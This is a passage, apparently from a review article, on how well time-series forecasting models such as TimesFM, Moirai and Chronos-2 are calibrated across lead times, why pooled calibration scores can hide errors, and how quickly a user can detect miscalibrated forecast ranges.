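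Overconfidence at long lead times is another recurring fault. Adler and colleagues found it in every model they ran by feeding its predictions back in as inputs. Michael and colleagues found a more extreme case in second-by-second traffic counts from a Romanian junction. TimesFM and Moirai were almost perfectly calibrated ten seconds ahead, but half an hour ahead, TimesFM's 80% ranges contained only about 7% of the outcomes and Moirai's about 24%. Coverage for TiRex and Chronos-2 stayed within six percentage points of 80%. The exact figures are uncertain because the recording was only about two hours long and allowed just two half-hour forecasts.

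A single calibration score can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model's 80% ranges cover 90% of outcomes one day ahead and 70% seven days ahead. Pooled in equal numbers, these forecasts have exactly 80% coverage. In the study of 55 configurations, the calibration error was 40% larger on average when measured separately at each lead time. Errors can also cancel between high and low forecasts. When Moirai-Small predicted high pollution in one dataset, 27% of outcomes fell below its predicted 10th percentile, although its overall calibration looked good. Applying the same correction to all forecasts could not remove that pattern.

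Past data from the new series helps, but not always. A correction based on the earliest forecasts improved calibration at each lead time for 62% of the combinations of model and dataset. In one success, it raised the share of later outcomes within Chronos-2's 90% ranges for daily traffic in Seattle from 77% to 91%. None of these studies fitted a correction on some datasets and tested it on one left out entirely, which would be the most direct test for a user without past data.

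Such a user can still detect a large fault soon after outcomes start to arrive. If a model's 80% ranges cover only 40% of outcomes, there is an 83% chance that at most five of the first ten outcomes will fall inside, assuming the outcomes are independent. With correct ranges, that would happen only 3% of the time. A smaller fault, such as 77% coverage instead of 90%, takes about fifty outcomes to detect with similar confidence. A river service gets fifty daily readings in less than two months but could wait decades for ten record floods. Each daily reading provides less evidence than an independent outcome would, because neighbouring days are so alike.
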